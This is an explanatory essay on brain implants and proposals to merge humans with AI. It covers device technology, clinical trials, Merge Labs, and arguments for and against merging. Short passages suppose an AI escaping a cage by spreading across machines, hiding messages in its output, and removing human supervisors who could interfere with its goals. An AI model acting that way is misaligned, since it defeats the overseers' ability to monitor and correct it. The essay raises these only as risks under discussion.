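# Merging humans with advanced AI through brain implants: whether it could work, who would have access, and what would become of the human mind

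## What brain implants are and what "merging" with AI could mean

Merging with AI is the proposal that people should join their minds to artificial intelligence, usually through a device in the brain, so that humanity can keep up with AI and avoid being ruled by it. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants. Critics argue that merged humans would fall behind anyway, that the resulting mind would no longer be the same person's, or that merging would divide people and put some under others' control.

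Existing implants are medical devices, and few people have them. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites one count of 67 people who took part in long-term implant trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader count of 214 patients. The implants are usually meant to help people with severe paralysis communicate or control a machine, and none joins a healthy person's thinking to an AI.

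Engineers call such a device a brain-computer interface, or BCI. It records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both, and exchanges signals with a computer. "Reading" means recording neural activity to infer what a person intends or perceives, and "writing" means stimulating neurons to produce a perception, a movement or some other effect. Reading is much more developed than writing.

### Neurons, electrodes and decoders

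A neuron signals with short electrical pulses. At rest, the inside of the cell has a slightly lower voltage than the outside. When enough input arrives from other neurons, channels in the cell's membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps and falls back within about a thousandth of a second. This pulse, called a spike, runs down the cell's output fibre to its junctions with other neurons, where it releases chemicals that make those neurons more or less likely to spike. One spike from a given neuron looks much like the next, so the information lies mostly in which neurons spike, how often and when.

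Each spike also changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can pick up the spikes of a single neuron, but one further away records the blended activity of many cells. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, estimates that electrodes on the brain's surface record the combined activity of about 500,000 surrounding neurons. Electrodes on the scalp must also record through skull and skin, and sensors inside the head have a signal-to-noise ratio about 100 times better.

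The same hardware can also write to the brain. A small pulse of current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire, and the person feels or sees something. Xing and colleagues describe five people who received more than 170 million such pulses in the part of the brain that handles touch, over periods of 2 to 10 years. In the person with the longest record, stimulation still produced touch sensations after ten years, although on average the current needed for a sensation gradually rose. On 53 occasions a sensation continued after the pulses stopped, usually for less than ten seconds but once for about nine and a half minutes. None of these sensations hurt. So far, electrodes have written only touches and spots of light into human brains, which is still far from writing words or ideas.

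The brain activity that electrodes record becomes useful only when software called a decoder turns it into commands, words or images. Jain and colleagues divide the decoder's work into four stages. It first removes noise from the signal, then extracts the features that vary with the person's intention (spike counts, for example, or the strength of a particular brain rhythm), then applies a mathematical model to find the pattern, and finally translates the pattern into a command for a device.

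### One cursor movement, from intention to screen

Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. He plays chess on a laptop. Suppose he wants to move the cursor right, towards a bishop.

He tries to move his hand to the right. The injury keeps the command from reaching his muscles, but his motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement, still produces it. This is why the approach works for paralysed people. Jain and colleagues note that imagining a movement changes the rhythms of this region in much the same way as making it.

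Electrodes pick up the resulting spikes. The implant has 64 threads, each thinner than a hair and carrying 16 electrodes. Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient* describes the threads as reaching a few millimetres into the motor cortex. A coin-sized unit set into the skull amplifies the voltages, digitises them and sends the data wirelessly to a computer.

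The decoder then counts the spikes on each electrode over a few hundredths of a second and computes a velocity. In the simplest version the formula is a weighted sum:

rightward speed = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ is the count on the first electrode minus its resting level, w₁ is the weight the decoder gives that electrode, and so on for all n electrodes. A second set of weights yields the upward speed. If a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 35 times when Arbaugh tries to move right and 5 times when he tries to move left (invented numbers), its electrode gets a positive weight for rightward speed. An estimate from one neuron would be jittery because its firing varies by chance from moment to moment, but across hundreds of electrodes much of this variation cancels out. To set the weights, the user attempts movements towards targets at known positions during a calibration session,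 and the software searches for the weights that best reproduce the known directions. Working decoders also smooth the output over time, and many use neural networks instead of a plain sum.

Arbaugh watches the cursor as it moves. If it drifts too high, he aims lower, which changes how his neurons fire and corrects the cursor's next velocity. The loop of action and feedback now runs through the screen. According to Tesla Mag, an enthusiast site that works from Neuralink's own publications, users begin by attempting a hand movement, but after some minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want.

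No part of this chain encodes anything about chess. The decoder is a statistical fit between spike counts and directions, and Arbaugh's reasons for moving the bishop affect it only through the hand movement he attempts.

The chain can also fail at the electrodes. Within weeks of Arbaugh's surgery, many of the threads had slipped out of the tissue, and Popular Science reported that about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes had stopped working. Neuralink changed how its software processed the remaining signals, and he regained control of the cursor. A study of other implants in *Nature Medicine*, summarised in Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026), makes that recovery less surprising. It found that decoding quality rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes. On such a curve, going from 100 electrodes to 200 helps about as much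 as going from 200 to 400, so losing most of the electrodes or adding thousands more changes decoding quality less than one might expect.

### Getting close to neurons, and the price of it

The clearest signals come from electrodes inside the brain tissue, but surgeons must open the skull to insert them, and they can tear small blood vessels and cause scarring. Much of the human evidence on these penetrating devices comes from BrainGate, an American research programme whose standard implant is a silicon chip with 96 electrodes. The *Nature Medicine* study, by BrainGate's own researchers, covered 20 of these chips in 14 people, with recordings of neurons lasting up to 7.3 years. On average, about 36 per cent of the electrodes picked up individual neurons, and that share fell by only 7 percentage points over the recording period, though three chips lost signal sharply in the first year. Xing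 and colleagues report 68 device-related adverse events over 12,203 participant-days, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin irritation and similar problems at the surgical cut or around the connector that comes through the scalp. No participant had an infection inside the skull that needed hospital treatment.

Surface grids lie on the brain, or on the membranes that cover it, without piercing the tissue. They record the combined activity of many neurons rather than the activity of single ones. One woman in Utrecht used a surface implant on her own at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was the only way she could start a conversation. Her use declined after about the sixth year and ended when control became unreliable, although her doctors found no technical fault. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a review of BCIs for stroke patients, ranks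 surface devices as less risky than penetrating ones but riskier than sensors worn outside the head. Xing and colleagues more cautiously describe the long-term risks as different, but not necessarily lower, which seems the better reading given how few people have been studied.

A third kind of device avoids open brain surgery. The New York company Synchron makes a mesh tube called the Stentrode, which a doctor feeds through the jugular vein into a blood vessel next to the motor cortex. In a trial with six participants, placement took a median of 20 minutes, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*, and none had a serious device-related event affecting the brain or blood vessels within the year. The electrodes record through the wall of the vein, so the signal is coarser; participants used it to point and click. An earlier study of four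 people found no clots or blockages in the vein after 12 months, but the protocol called for two anti-clotting drugs for three months and aspirin for the rest of the year. Xing and colleagues add that such a short record cannot show whether doctors could safely remove the device later.

Ultrasound devices would not need electrodes in the brain tissue. Sound waves can track the changes in blood flow that follow neural activity, and focused beams can stimulate neurons deep in the brain. Merge Labs, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is pursuing this approach. Its main weakness is that blood flow responds slowly. In magnetic resonance imaging, which relies on a related response, Jain and colleagues put the peak at 3 to 6 seconds after the neurons fire. A cursor with that much delay would be hard to steer. Bone also weakens and distorts sound, and ultrasound has far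 less long-term human follow-up than electrode devices.

### Where human trials stand in late 2026

In 2006 the BrainGate team reported that Matthew Nagle, a paralysed young man, could move a cursor, open email and play video games using only neural signals from a brain implant. Since then, companies have made the hardware wireless and begun to seek permission to sell it.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which tests whether a device is safe and effective enough to be sold. The trial is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Neuralink calls it the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface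 (BCI) in the United States, and says that more than 30 people have received its implant in earlier studies. Candidates must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable caregiver, and should expect to commit about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). The company has not said how many people it will enrol. Neuralink would still have to apply for permission to sell the implant, and the FDA's review could take another 12 to 18 months.

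Synchron has paused trials of its second-generation device because the cable that carries signals from the implant to the electronics did not perform as it should, according to WIRED reporting relayed in Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron told WIRED that it had made the decision itself, without an order from the FDA, and that it had found no safety problem. It will resume recruitment once it has improved the hardware, but it has given no date.

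Other American companies are at earlier stages. Paradromics announced in September 2026 that the first participant in its study, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had used a penetrating implant to speak in real time in words she chose, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. Precision Neuroscience (2026) says surgeons have placed its surface grid in almost 100 patients, but the company is still working towards a long-term implant study.

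In March 2026 China's medical products regulator approved the sale of NEO, an implanted BCI made by Neuracle Technology of Shanghai with Tsinghua University, after 36 procedures in trials. Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant* cites a claim by the state news agency Xinhua that this was the first market launch of an invasive BCI anywhere. (Implants that mainly stimulate, such as deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, have been on sale for decades.) NEO has eight sensors, which rest on the outer membrane of the brain, a position that favours safety and an early licence over closeness to the neurons. It drives an air-powered glove that closes the user's hand around a cup or a bottle. The approval covers adults up to the age of 60 with spinal injuries in the neck who cannot grasp with their fingers but keep some use of the upper arm. Liberal.gr's *Κίνα*,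 drawing on Bloomberg, attributes this narrow scope partly to the device's few channels and their distance from the neurons.

### Restoring a function and enhancing a healthy one

All of these trials try to compensate for abilities lost to illness or injury, mostly by working around the loss. The Neuralink implant gives a paralysed person another way to use a computer but does not reverse the paralysis, as Antena 3's *Neuralink a primit aprobare în SUA pentru un implant* (2026) reports, citing Newsweek. Some NEO users have also regained a little function of their own.

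Enhancement means giving a healthy person abilities beyond those they already have, and the companies are considering it. Paradromics says its platform is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Contrary Research, which writes company profiles for investors, reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved safe in patients.

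Success at restoring lost abilities does not carry over to enhancing healthy people, because an implant's benefit depends on what the person can already do. For someone who could only tap a screen with a stick held in the mouth, as Arbaugh did, controlling a cursor by thought is a very large gain. A healthy person can already use a mouse by hand, so the same implant would have to work better than that, and by enough to justify brain surgery. Patients' results can show that a device functions and how often it does harm, but not that a healthy person would gain from it.

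### Three things that people call merging

Merging, in the broadest sense, is any lasting union of a human mind with an AI system. The word covers three proposals that differ in what they would require and how they would affect a person.

With a faster link, the AI stays a separate system and the implant only speeds up communication with it. A lawyer might ask a chatbot a question by silently forming the words, and hear the answer through an earpiece. She saves the time it would take to type. The chatbot still does its reasoning in a data centre, and she still has to listen to the answer, understand it and decide whether to believe it.

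An added layer would take part in the person's thinking, like another region of the brain. As the same lawyer read a contract, a machine component connected to her cortex would compare a clause with ten thousand others, and the clause would strike her as wrong before she could say why. This would happen without her asking a question or receiving a message, and the suspicion would feel like her own. Such a device would have to read and write across large parts of the brain at once, in patterns the rest of the brain could use.

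Gradual replacement goes further still, with machine parts taking over the functions of brain tissue until little or no tissue is left. A surgeon might first replace a damaged piece of the hippocampus, a structure that the brain needs to form new memories, with a chip that does the same job. That chip alone would be a prosthesis, but the surgeon might then replace the neighbouring piece a few years later, then the next, and eventually healthy tissue as well. Each chip would have to reproduce what the tissue did and how it changed with experience.

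Many disputes about merging arise because people switch between these forms in the middle of an argument. A supporter may say that merging has begun because implants already work in patients, then promise minds that think at machine speed. But the working implants are evidence of a limited faster link, while the promise is about an added layer. Critics make the same mistake when they object to merging in general because nobody would survive the process. That worry is serious for gradual replacement but very weak for a quicker way of typing.

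The loose usage is common in writing about the devices. In *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh for LIFE magazine, Vance writes that while other people reach AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it "fused right into his brain". Precision Neuroscience, which makes a grid of electrodes for patients with paralysis, speaks of "connecting human and artificial intelligence". Every device now in human trials is at most a faster link to a computer, and a limited one. Arbaugh can move a cursor to a chatbot's window and type a question, which he could do more slowly before the implant with a stick held in his mouth. The implant sends signals from his attempted hand movements to a laptop but sends nothing back into his brain, so he reads the chatbot's answer on the screen.

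## The case for merging

Supporters of merging start from the prediction that machines will become better than people at nearly every kind of thinking, and that this will probably not be stopped. In "The Merge", a blog post of December 2017, Sam Altman wrote that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or work out what a successful merge would look like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.) Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, quotes the passage in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He is unsure that merging would let people keep pace with AI, but thinks they may well lose their primacy if they do not try.

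Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, find the same reasoning in Elon Musk and call it the standard one. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. AI will surpass unaided humans at nearly every kind of thinking.
2. Nobody will stop this from happening.
3. People who stay separate from such AI will lose their influence over events.
4. A close enough union with AI would let people share its powers.
5. So people should build that union.

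Only the fourth step concerns brain implants, and no trial in patients has yet tested it. The conclusion also requires that nothing less drastic would work, a premise supporters often leave out. If governments could restrict AI, or developers could build AI that reliably did what people wanted, people might keep their influence without surgery.

The first step, however, could be weaker and still cause concern. Erler and Müller did not expect superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking) in the near term. But they thought systems with superhuman ability in single fields could already threaten many occupations, and that people might respond by seeking closer integration with AI through BCIs.

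### A new layer for the brain

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has given the most literal account of how merging might work. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012) he described the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, language and planning, as a hierarchy of about 300 million similar units that each recognise a pattern. Units near the bottom respond to simple patterns such as the crossbar of a capital A, and units near the top to abstract ones such as irony. If the neocortex works this way, adding levels on top should allow more abstract thought. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he expected people to gain those levels in the 2030s. Microscopic robots would enter the brain through its smallest blood vessels and connect the upper neocortex to artificial levels running on computers in data centres. R&D World reports his forecast that intelligence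 will "expand a millionfold" by 2045.

Kurzweil is describing an added layer, since the artificial levels would help form the thought itself. (Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed a comparable "exocortex" in 2012.) Nobody has built the robots his plan requires, though, and the plan depends on a strong reading of his theory, in which the units are so alike, and the connections between levels so regular, that an artificial level could join on at the top.

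Musk's case for merging rests on speed. He argues that people are already cyborgs, because they use phones and computers to store information and answer questions, but that slow output holds them back. They take in information quickly through their eyes and send it out slowly through their thumbs and speech. Talking to the podcaster Lex Fridman in August 2024, he put average human output over a whole day at less than one bit per second, reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and people do not produce that many words or word fragments. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a word usually carries several bits, so his estimate is rough.) He said that for a machine that exchanges trillions of bits per second, talking with a person would be like talking to a tree.

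Musk's long-term remedy is a "tertiary layer" of AI added to the brain's existing two. Tim Urban explained the idea in a 2017 essay, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, which the pseudonymous blogger niplav quotes at length in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. The first two layers are the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion and basic drives, and the cortex. When the limbic system produces hunger, people say "I'm hungry", without assigning the hunger to a part of the brain. Musk expects them to treat an AI layer in the same way. If it solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it, and if it disagreed with their plan, they would feel in two minds. Urban admits that he struggled with this idea and kept picturing a voice in his head, until he reread Musk's remarks and felt that he understood.

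Urban's account conveys what the union is meant to feel like but gives no mechanism for producing that feeling. niplav also doubts the comparison, because the limbic system is not an agent with its own goals and more intelligence than the cortex, as an AI layer might be. Musk's two claims support different forms of merging. Getting words out of the brain faster would only speed up communication. A tertiary layer would need much more than bandwidth, because a faster connection does not by itself make an AI part of the user's mind.

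The claim that people are already cyborgs is also imprecise. Erler and Müller separate tools from enhancements that change how a person functions. A calculator multiplies for its users but doesn't improve their own ability at arithmetic. By that standard a phone is a tool, and it would still be one if people could access it faster. Some philosophers count certain tools as parts of the mind, but they would then have to count a good notebook too, and a notebook doesn't give anyone the powers of a superintelligence.

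Musk has held much the same position for years. In 2019, according to R&D World, he spoke of a "scalable high-bandwidth brain-machine interface system" that would let people merge with AI if they chose. Science Focus' *Your brain may not be private for much longer* describes his long-term goal as "human/AI symbiosis", which he considers important for the whole species. Erler and Müller find the details of how implants would take people from controlling a cursor to merging with AI "much less clear".

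### Keeping people in charge

Altman's 2017 post bases its case more on the danger of conflict than on speed. He thought that superhuman AI would arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. If humans and machines then both wanted to be the dominant species, they would come into conflict, so he preferred a single team whose members cared about one another. He wrote that most guesses seemed to put the merge between 2025 and 2075, and that it might happen through electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot.

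He also wrote that the merge had already begun. As evidence he offered phones that "control us and tell us what to do when", social media feeds that determine how people feel, and search engines that decide what they think. These are odd examples for a supporter to choose, because they show people losing influence as they become entangled with machines, which merging was supposed to prevent. Merging can protect people only if they keep some control, and Altman's definition is too broad to guarantee that.

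*My techno-optimism* (November 2023), by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discusses how people could keep steering AI. Many image generators take one instruction and do the rest alone, but an artist and an AI could instead improve a picture together in steps. Buterin likes this kind of cooperation but doubts it would last if people kept working by hand. He expects someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government can watch every small group with a few processors. BCIs would be the next step because they could cut the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later stages, which he concedes get weird, might include biological improvements to the brain and then uploading minds to computers.

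Buterin wants people to keep real agency in a world with superintelligence, where they might otherwise live much like pets. He also makes a safety argument. If giving an AI feedback at every step is slow and tiring, people will hand it the high-level planning, and it may then pursue something they never wanted. Quicker feedback would make them less inclined to do that. This is the most practical of the arguments for merging, because it concerns a specific habit that a faster link might change, and researchers could test it on a modest scale before superintelligence exists. Such a test would not show, however, that people could keep giving useful feedback to a system far more capable than they are.

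Trent McConaghy, a technologist who uses the label "bci/acc" (for accelerating brain-computer interfaces), reaches merging by elimination. His slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, are undated but show consumer headsets from 2023. They go through the other ways of dealing with superintelligence:

- People could let AI take over as the next stage of evolution, but humanity wants a role in the future.
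- They could keep AI in a cage and unplug it if necessary, but a smart system would spread itself across many machines, and humans are gullible.
- They could slow AI down, but there are "no actual brakes".
- They could give everyone AI and speed it up, but AI would still overtake them.
- They could add safeguards to a finished AI, but users would keep finding ways around them.

The remaining option is a "competitive substrate", meaning human minds that run on hardware able to compete with AI. McConaghy would start with products that need no surgery. Eye-tracking glasses could let people send silent messages, or record what they see and replay it later as a kind of perfect memory. He expects customers then to want more performance, and governments to allow more invasive devices because they fear AI or because smaller countries will allow them first. A silicon "co-brain" would offer at least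 a hundred times the storage and computing power of a biological brain, but little of it would be usable at first because the connection is slow. As the connection improved, the machine would gradually take over the thinking and eventually replace the biological brain. McConaghy bases his claim that the result is "all still you" on a comparison with a bicycle, which he says becomes part of the rider.

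His argument by elimination depends on ruling out each alternative, but he gives each only about one line. He dismisses the idea of asking an AI to solve the problem with a clown emoji. He also does not really rule out aligning an AI while it grows. On whether anyone could align something a thousand times smarter than humans, he answers that one should start with a system about as smart as humans, which sounds more like advice than a reason to reject the option.

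Ball, writing shortly before Apple's Vision Pro headset went on sale in early 2024, defends a much milder kind of merging. He compares AI to writing, which let people look at their own thoughts and so build longer chains of reasoning. He concentrates on devices worn outside the head, such as earphones that sense brain activity, and accepts that a breakthrough in interface design might be enough. Ball also argues that an AI with access to brain data might be able to draw on people's tacit knowledge, which they can use but could not write down. For example, if someone had an essay half in mind, an AI would pick up the connections between its themes, including some the person had not noticed, and write it in seconds. No device can do this yet, and Ball leaves open who would then have written the essay.

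He wants individuals to decide for themselves whether to merge, but worries that they may be unable to opt out. That worry follows from the third premise, since people who would lose their influence by staying separate can hardly be said to choose freely. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* described investors preparing for a future in which people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

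### Merge Labs

The company in that headline announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. Its backers include OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell. Dazed's *Braaains* says OpenAI reportedly made the largest single investment, of an undisclosed amount. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) says the company has not published a valuation, but TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round* cites press reports of about $850 million.

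OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says Altman is a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Two other co-founders, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, come from Tools for Humanity, Altman's identity-verification company. The scientists are Mikhail Shapiro of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that developed ultrasound devices for the brain. OpenAI will also work with Merge on AI models for scientific research and expects AI to help interpret weak and noisy brain signals. OpenAI therefore has a stake in both the AI that people are supposed to keep up with and a device for keeping up with it.

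In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, Blania said such a device was as important as human-level AI itself, because it would make that AI meaningful to people. The founders want to reach many more neurons than electrodes can, across most of the brain, without putting hardware into the tissue. Ultrasound travels many centimetres into the brain, and Norman says it can resolve details of about a tenth of a millimetre. By itself, though, it mainly tracks blood flow, which lags seconds behind neural activity. Merge therefore wants neurons to carry "molecular reporters", proteins that change the returning echo according to what the cell is doing.

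Shapiro's laboratory has worked for years on one possible reporter, the gas vesicle, a tiny air-filled protein shell that some microbes use to float. The air makes the vesicle stand out in an ultrasound image. In a brain, a gene therapy would presumably give neurons the instructions to make the protein themselves. The ultrasound device might at first sit under the skull, on the brain's outer membrane, and perhaps one day outside the head.

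Researchers have published parts of this scheme:

- Norman and colleagues used ultrasound to decode which of eight directions monkeys were planning to move in. The average error was under 40 degrees, according to Caltech's *Ultrasound Enables Less Invasive Brain–Machine Interfaces*, where pure guessing among eight evenly spaced directions would give 90. The system did not need daily recalibration.
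- Forest's team detected brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries, as Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports.
- Gas vesicles have given first demonstrations of sensing calcium, which flows into neurons when they fire. *Engineering Ultrasonic Reporters for Imaging Cellular Enzyme Activity*, a Caltech thesis, adds sensors for several enzymes, and describes sensing a wide range of them in mammalian cells as having been an open challenge.
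- Until recently, scientists had to modify cells outside the body before ultrasound could show their genes at work. Shivaei, Cheung and colleagues, in *Ultrasound imaging of in situ transcriptional activity in opaque tissue*, a preprint from Shapiro's group, report doing it in place. Gene activity is a much slower signal than a spike.

None of these studies put reporter proteins into a human brain. Outside Merge, Vanderbilt University's *Towards transcranial functional ultrasound imaging through the adult skull* (2026) describes measurements through the intact skulls of 13 healthy adults. The ultrasound signal closely followed changes in blood volume as participants alternately held their breath and breathed normally. This is useful evidence that ultrasound can pass through adult bone and back. But holding one's breath affects blood flow throughout the brain, and detecting a particular intention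 would require picking up much subtler changes.

The rest of the case for merging relies on announced plans. In its launch post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*, Merge calls for increasing bandwidth and brain coverage "by several orders of magnitude" (each order is a factor of ten). Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge plans to begin with medical trials, has not said which products it will offer, and speaks of its work "in decades rather than years".

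A rival, Bridge Neurotech, may produce human data sooner. Its founder, Will Biederman, also co-founded Forest. The company launched on 6 October 2026 with $13.5 million and plans a wearable ultrasound device that needs no implant. It is already enrolling healthy adults in California, who will do simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity, according to Constantin (2026), in *'The pieces are finally in place'*.

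Even if Merge's technology works, the first result may be modest: a faster, convenient link to ChatGPT. Landymore recalls in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* that Altman has said he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond.

### How implants might make AI safer

Some supporters hope that BCIs would also help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good for people. niplav collected ways they might do this. niplav also points out that Nick Bostrom's 2014 doubts about implants, which critics often cite against this idea, concern implants as a way of building superintelligence and leave open whether they could help make it safe.

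One way implants might make AI safer is by making humans smarter. An implant might let a researcher look up facts in mid-conversation, hold eleven items in mind instead of about seven, or pass a complicated mental model straight to a colleague. This might speed up alignment research, but it might also speed up research on making AI more powerful, since the people doing that work could buy the same implants. To improve safety on balance, the devices would have to reach alignment researchers first or make their users wiser as well as cleverer.

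Implants might also supply richer data about human values. Developers already train AI systems on people's judgements, for instance by asking which of two answers is better. A click records only the choice, whereas a brain recording might also show that the person hesitated or disliked both answers. niplav describes a version in which an AI would present possible outcomes, a person with a BCI would signal how desirable each one was, and the AI would aim for those that scored highest. A bolder proposal is to find where the brain stores its values and connect the AI to that. But niplav cites work by Hayden and Niv (2021) suggesting that there may be no such place, and doubts that the brain cleanly separates what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else.

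The third hope is that merging would allow closer supervision of AI, which is similar to Buterin's argument. A person linked to an AI might follow its reasoning as it happened and notice, say, that it was hiding messages in its output. Augmented humans could even take over the component most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, and leave short-term tasks to the AI. But an AI with different goals would have a reason to get rid of anyone able to interfere with them, so a human supervisor inside the system would be safest with an AI that was already aligned and therefore needed supervision least.

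These are separate ideas for using BCIs, and nobody has joined them into a plan. niplav searched for a full account of how implants would lead to safe AI, asked on two forums used by alignment researchers, and found nothing satisfactory. Urban's essay was the most thorough text available, but its central passage leaves the method unclear. On niplav's reading, most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction, and a person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback or inspect its workings, only more slowly. niplav found it worrying that a whole company had been built around a vision with "no clearly articulated path to success". Collecting the arguments still raised niplav's estimate of the value of BCI research for alignment, by a factor of perhaps 1.5. To answer this criticism, supporters would have to explain which decisions the human part would make, what signals the implant would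 need to carry for that, and why a much more capable AI would keep acting on those signals.

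## The case that merged humans could not keep pace with AI

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reasons for doubting the assumption, made by supporters of merging, that a close enough union with AI would give people a share of its powers. He was asking which technologies might produce a superintelligence, and he thought brain implants were unlikely to do so. His reasons also bear on the question supporters of merging ask, which is whether implants could help people keep up with a superintelligence that somebody else builds. He answered that question directly in the next chapter: "Biological humans, even if enhanced, will be outclassed."

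### Bostrom's argument

*SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes his reasons: implants carry substantial health risks, the eyes and ears are hard for them to outperform, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. The full argument has five steps, whose force varies with the form of merging.

Bostrom's first objection is the risk of surgery. Implanting electrodes can cause infection, bleeding or cognitive decline, and the electrodes can slip out of place. He cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A patient who can walk again because of the implant may accept that, but a healthy volunteer would want a very large gain in return. The objection is strongest against a faster link, which offers the smallest gain, though it would disappear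 if a wearable device could do the same job. An added layer would need hardware across much of the brain, and gradual replacement would need repeated operations. Both would be more dangerous, but the possible gains are also larger, and people who expected machines to take over might accept the danger. The risk of surgery therefore limits how many people would merge, but it doesn't show that those who did would fall behind.

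Bostrom also argues that healthy people can already get most of the benefits through their eyes and hands. The retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is well adapted to interpreting them. When he wrote, patients with implants could type only a few words a minute. They do much better now, and the first participant in Paradromics's study speaks in real time, but healthy people can already do that. Bostrom pointed out that, for healthy people, even an implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software do. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) expects the pairing of AI with BCIs to be among AI's most transformative uses within a decade, yet it too concentrates on people who cannot speak or move, or whose disorders resist treatment.

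This second step is close to decisive against a faster link that only carries words. Supporters can reply that words themselves limit what a person can convey to an AI. *BCI for an AI world*, published by the company e184, gives the example of someone designing a house with an AI. She has to describe it in writing, which conveys only part of what she pictures, and then correct the result repeatedly. An implant that sent the picture itself would do something that no microphone does. No device can do this yet, and e184 has a commercial interest in the idea because it wants to develop BCIs, but the example identifies a benefit that Bostrom's comparison leaves out.

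An added layer is harder to dismiss in this way, because its contributions would not arrive as messages. Bostrom considers the hope that a brain permanently connected to a device would gradually learn to use its signals, as an infant learns to interpret signals from its eyes. He answers that if a brain can learn to read unfamiliar data sent to the cortex, engineers could send the same data through the eyes or ears instead. That is a good answer for a device that only supplies information, but it does not cover one that also reads what the rest of the brain is doing and responds from moment to moment. The argument does not apply to gradual replacement at all, since the purpose of replacement is not communication.

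The third step is Bostrom's argument that extra data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the neural machinery that makes sense of the data also improved. If an implant delivered ten thousand contract clauses to a lawyer's brain in a second, she would still need to work out what they meant. This is a strong reason to doubt that a faster link would lead to superhuman thought, although it doesn't address Musk's complaint that people are slow to get their thoughts out. It is a weaker objection to an added layer or gradual replacement, because both are meant to upgrade the machinery itself.

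Bostrom then says that this machinery includes almost all of the brain, so people would really need a "whole brain prosthesis". Gradual replacement aims for exactly that. His argument does not rule out an added layer, however, because even if understanding draws on nearly the whole brain, some improvement may be possible without upgrading every part. Bostrom himself describes a case of partial improvement. Researchers gave rats an implant that read signals from one area of the hippocampus, through a dozen or two electrodes, and passed them on to a similar number of neurons in another area. A processor learned to distinguish two patterns, one for "right lever" and one for "left lever". The implant restored the memory when the researchers blocked the natural connection. When it sent an especially clear version of the pattern, the rats did better on the task than they normally could.

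He had good reasons not to expect too much from this. The experiment involved only two memories, and the connection between those two brain areas runs mostly one way, whereas much of the cortex has feedback loops that are harder to decipher. The improvement might also have had a hidden drawback, for example by making a rat slower to unlearn the task when conditions changed. And people, unlike rats, can write things down instead of relying on an implant. Still, the experiment shows that a device can improve one function without replacing the whole brain. How far such improvements could add up is an open question, and Bostrom's fourth step does not settle it.

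Bostrom finally observes that a device able to replace almost the whole brain would already be human-level AI, making surgery unnecessary, because "a computer might as well have a metal casing as one of bone." This objection applies at least partly to implants that add a layer to the brain, but not to those that provide a faster link to an AI that exists separately. Bostrom also notes that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a device that passed thoughts directly between two brains would have to translate between them in real time. Anyone who understood neural computation well enough to build that translator could probably build a brain-like AI directly. A commenter under the forum post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argues similarly that silicon able to usefully extend a person's neurons would itself be a superintelligence, so "extreme control would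 be needed."

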